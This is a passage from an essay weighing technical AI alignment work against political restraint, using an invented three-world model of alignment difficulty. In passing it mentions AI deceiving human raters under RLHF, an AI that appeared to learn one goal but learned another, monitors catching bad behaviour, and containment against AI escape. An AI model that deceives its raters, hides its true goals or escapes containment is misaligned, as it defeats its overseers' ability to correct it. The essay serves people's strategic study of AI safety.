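Some advocates think technical alignment research should mostly stop. Carlsmith quotes MIRI's 2024 strategy update, which reported that Yudkowsky and Soares believed "humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". Their preferred route is for human enhancement to produce better researchers first. If they are right, restraint is needed to keep everyone alive until then.

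Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research, which studies what happens inside an AI model, so his view may be less absolute than the update implies.

People who take this position usually doubt that automating technical work will make it succeed. They think an AI able to do the hardest parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust with it. Others expect a period when AI systems are capable enough to help but still weak enough to control. Chen and colleagues' agents were controllable, but nobody has shown that they could do the hardest parts of that research.

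Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but rejects an exclusive focus on it. He thinks technical work could make a meaningful difference in many plausible futures, with or without a slowdown. He accepts that focusing on restraint would make more sense for someone highly confident that humanity could survive only through an international ban lasting decades, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident.

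Greenblatt starts from politics and arrives at different priorities. He would put most effort into his Plans C and D, in which safety depends on a leading company or on a small team inside one. The small team would try to use its AI systems to produce useful safety research and prepare to hand over to plausibly safe systems.

His position affects which technical projects are worth pursuing. A team with three months and a sceptical boss can't use a method that needs ten years of development or doubles the cost of training, but a cheap monitor that catches half of all bad behaviour could help them a lot. Restraint still matters on his view, since a company with a lead has to be willing to use that time for safety work, but persuading the company's staff and leaders may matter more than persuading senators.

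### Three possible worlds

An invented model shows how much of this dispute depends on the difficulty of alignment. Suppose the world is one of three kinds:

- In the easy world, developers solve alignment in the normal course of their work, and extra effort makes no difference to survival.
- In the middle world, either more technical work or a short slowdown can help.
- In the hard world, present technical work achieves nothing, and only a long slowdown helps.

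A funder gives these worlds probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. One unit of technical work, perhaps $10 million, raises the chance of survival in the middle world by 0.02 percentage points. Since that world has a 40% probability, the overall gain is 0.008 points.

One unit of restraint work raises the chance of a short slowdown by 0.05 points and the chance of a long one by 0.01 points. The short slowdown would add 40 points to survival in the middle world, and the long one would add 60 points in the hard world. The gain from restraint is therefore

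(0.05 × 40% × 40%) + (0.01 × 60% × 30%) = 0.008 + 0.0018 = 0.0098 pp

Restraint comes out slightly ahead. The result changes a great deal with the funder's beliefs about difficulty:

| Easy, middle, hard | Gain from technical work | Gain from restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 25%, 5% | 0.0050 pp | 0.0053 pp |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 0.0080 pp | 0.0098 pp |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 0.0010 pp | 0.0064 pp |

In the last row, restraint leads by about six to one. All three funders agree about politics and about what each unit of work achieves in each world, and differ only in which world they think they live in.

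The two kinds of work tie in the middle world because of the numbers chosen, so the ranking depends on the hard world. If technical work were 50% more effective and added 0.03 points in the middle world, it would beat restraint in the second row, by 0.012 to 0.0098, but still lose by about four to one in the last. Restraint would then be better only if the hard world were at least 1.7 times as likely as the middle one. The probability of the easy world affects how much good anyone can do, but not which kind of work is better.

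A modest amount of backfire also reverses the close result in the second row. If each unit of restraint work does 0.002 points of expected harm, its net gain there falls to 0.0078, just below that of technical work. In the last row, restraint is still more than four times as good as technical work after subtracting the same harm.

The extreme difficulty of alignment wouldn't by itself justify working only on restraint, because restraint's six-to-one lead depends on two further assumptions. The first is that technical work does nothing in the hard world. If a unit of technical work adds even 0.005 points there, its total gain in the last row rises from 0.001 to 0.0055, almost level with restraint. The second is that effort can change the chance of a long slowdown. If it can't, restraint also gains only 0.001 points in the last row, and both kinds of work are close to useless.

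Evidence about today's models won't easily settle how hard alignment is. Chen and colleagues' results are what one would expect in the easy or middle world, but they also fit the hard one, where the fatal problems appear only in systems more capable than any yet tested. The incidents of 2026 fit all three as well, since developers might fix the underlying faults or only hide them. People therefore rely on general views about intelligence and research that they formed years ago and are slow to change. It would help if more of them published how much they expect each extra year of work to reduce the risk, as well as how large they think it is now.

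### Why a mixture usually makes sense, and when it doesn't

Restraint and technical work make each other more valuable. Suppose misalignment risk is 20%, researchers remove 15% of the remaining risk each year, and better research methods would raise that rate to 16%. The better methods would remove an extra 0.2 percentage points of risk in one year, or an extra 0.43 over a three-year pause.

Technical researchers can also help bring about the pause. Carlsmith notes that their work can strengthen the case for restraint, and Larsen and colleagues wanted more papers for that reason. One of their examples showed an AI system that seemed to have learned one goal but had learned another. Officials may find a result that laboratories can repeat harder to dismiss than a thought experiment.

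This relationship does not always hold. If a pause stops researchers from running capable models, much of the extra time is wasted. Safety work may also fix visible faults but leave hidden ones, making a dangerous system look trustworthy and weakening political support for restraint. Some safety methods make AI products more useful, which can speed up development.

The standard example of the last problem is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they like. In a discussion of the argument by Larsen and colleagues, Oliver Habryka said that this method rewards a model for deceiving its raters. Another participant replied that raters could reduce this by looking for deception, but agreed that the method was too closely tied to making models more capable. Any comparison that counts the harm done by efforts at restraint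 should also count the harm done by technical work.

Crowding is another reason to support both kinds of work. Three restraint groups with 35 staff between them probably have more good opportunities left than a technical safety field of 600, unless political campaigns need to reach some minimum size before they achieve anything. In that case a few extra people might make no difference, and a funder should either pay for a campaign of at least that size or not fund one.

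These are reasons for the field as a whole to do both kinds of work, and for a foundation to fund both if it is large enough to use up the best opportunities in one. But a donor with $10,000 won't noticeably change the return on either, so she does the most good by giving it all to whichever looks better on the margin. If other donors later use up the best opportunities there, she can switch.

Individuals also differ far more than dollars do. In the second row of the table, restraint is about 1.2 times as valuable as technical work, so anyone who is 25% better at technical work than at restraint, relative to the average person in each field, should choose technical work. In the last row, she would have to be more than six times as good at technical work to make the same choice. Personal fit should therefore decide for most people with moderate views about how hard alignment is, but it matters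 less for someone almost certain that alignment is too hard for present researchers.

Larsen and colleagues thought that six to twelve months of trying was often enough to show whether someone had a reasonable chance of becoming an exceptional alignment researcher. They thought it was fairly easy to identify the top 10–20% of junior researchers, but extremely hard to tell who among the top 10% would become exceptional. They suggested that people with promising ideas stay in research, and that those who had tried for years without finding any consider buying time, especially if they explained things well and understood how machine learning researchers think.

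Habryka thought this advice would make the world a lot worse if many people followed it, even though he considered buying time one of the best things he could do himself. He feared a community organised around advocacy would exaggerate, lose its ability to reason and drive away honest people. He also thought telling people how powerful AI would become mostly made them want to help build it. He guessed that people somewhat above average in ability might do more to buy time, but expected that most efforts by less capable people would do harm.

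His warning gives a failed researcher good reason to be careful about assuming that politics will be easier. It applies less to somebody with ten years' experience drafting legislation, who has no comparable skill in alignment research to give up. The warning is also from 2022, when almost nobody outside the field was paying attention. Now that Congress has several AI bills before it, staying away won't prevent a political fight, though clumsy newcomers could still make it worse.

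### Work that serves both

Many projects could count as either restraint or technical safety work. Evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, are technical work, but Larsen and colleagues counted them as a way of buying time because a frightening result might persuade several companies to slow down. Researchers also use evaluations to find what needs fixing, and a conditional pause can't work without them.

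Three organisations that mainly run evaluations had about 100 staff in 2025, roughly a sixth of the estimated technical safety staff that year. Counting them as restraint staff instead would make the balance between restraint and technical safety look quite different. But tests can miss the danger, as Anthropic's audits did in 2026, so a funder might do better to pay for tests of severe failures that nobody has yet observed than for more precise measurements of familiar ones.

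Security is similar. Better protection against theft keeps a model's secrets from rivals and careless groups, and stronger containment makes it harder for an AI system to escape. Suppose stolen secrets would cut the leading developer's lead from seven months to four. If the developer would have used its whole lead for safety work, and the risk starts at 20%, preventing the theft lowers the risk by about one percentage point at the rates of late progress that Bostrom assumes. If the developer would have used the extra three months to build a stronger system, preventing the theft helps much less and might do harm.

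Building devices to verify an AI treaty is also technical work whose benefit comes through restraint, as is looking for a way to check a safety case without exposing a company's methods. These projects suit good engineers who are pessimistic about alignment, because they can use their skills without believing that present researchers will solve alignment.
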